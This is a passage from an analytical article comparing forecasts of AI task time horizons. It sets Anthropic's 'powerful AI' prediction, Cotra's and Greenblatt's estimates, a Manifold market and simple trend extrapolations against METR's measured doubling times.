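Anthropic made a bolder forecast in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's definition, which includes matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Greenblatt was sceptical, and calculated that a path to that result would need time horizons to double in less than a month. The doubling time METR measured, 3.6 months, is far slower, but the deadline is still a few months away. The forecast might also come true even if METR's time horizons don't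 follow that path.

### Would extending the trend have done better?

The simplest alternative to expert judgement is to project the best model's horizon a year ahead from the trend. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 5 hours. The next table shows that horizon projected 12 months ahead, using the doubling times METR had published by the end of January 2026.

| Trend extended | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
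|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| Models of 2024, from METR's first paper | 4.7 months | 29 hours |
| Models since 2023, on the larger suite | 4.3 months | 35 hours |
| Models since 2024, on the larger suite | 2.9 months | 88 hours |

Extending the trend since 2023 comes closest to the actual figure of about 40 hours, closer than Cotra's January median or the METR poll. Greenblatt's 170-day doublings, counted from GPT-5 in August 2025, would have given only about 16 hours by November 2026. But two of the table's four simple trend extensions did worse than Cotra's median, and choosing which trend to extend is also a judgement.

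METR published the larger suite's doubling times on 29 January, two weeks after Cotra's forecast and well after the poll. The trend of 2024's models was already available, and extending it would have given 29 hours, slightly better than her 24. She had in effect started from the slow trend and moved part of the way towards the fast one, and she would have come closer by moving further.

Traders on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* had access to the January figures. In March 2026 their odds implied a median of just under 4 months, close to METR's November estimate of 3.6 months. They gave an 18% chance to a doubling time under 3 months and a 5% chance to one over 7 months, so they had largely accepted the recent trend. The question will resolve on data up to 31 December, and METR's new tasks will count only if they are a clear successor to the old ones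 with comparable difficulty.

The commentary *METR Time Horizons* extrapolated tenfold annual growth in time horizons, which would take them from Opus 4.5's 5 hours to 50 hours in a year. But it predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning came to take up a sizable share of compute. METR's November estimate was again tenfold a year, so the extrapolation has so far been more accurate than the predicted slowdown, although that prediction has another year to run.

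On the benchmarks for 2025, by contrast, Pimpale's formula was only slightly more accurate than the crowd on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and much less accurate on RE-Bench. The evidence for simply extending the recent trend therefore comes almost entirely from one quantity over one year, when that trend happened to continue. In a year when the pace changed sharply, such as 2024, anyone who anticipated the change would have done better.
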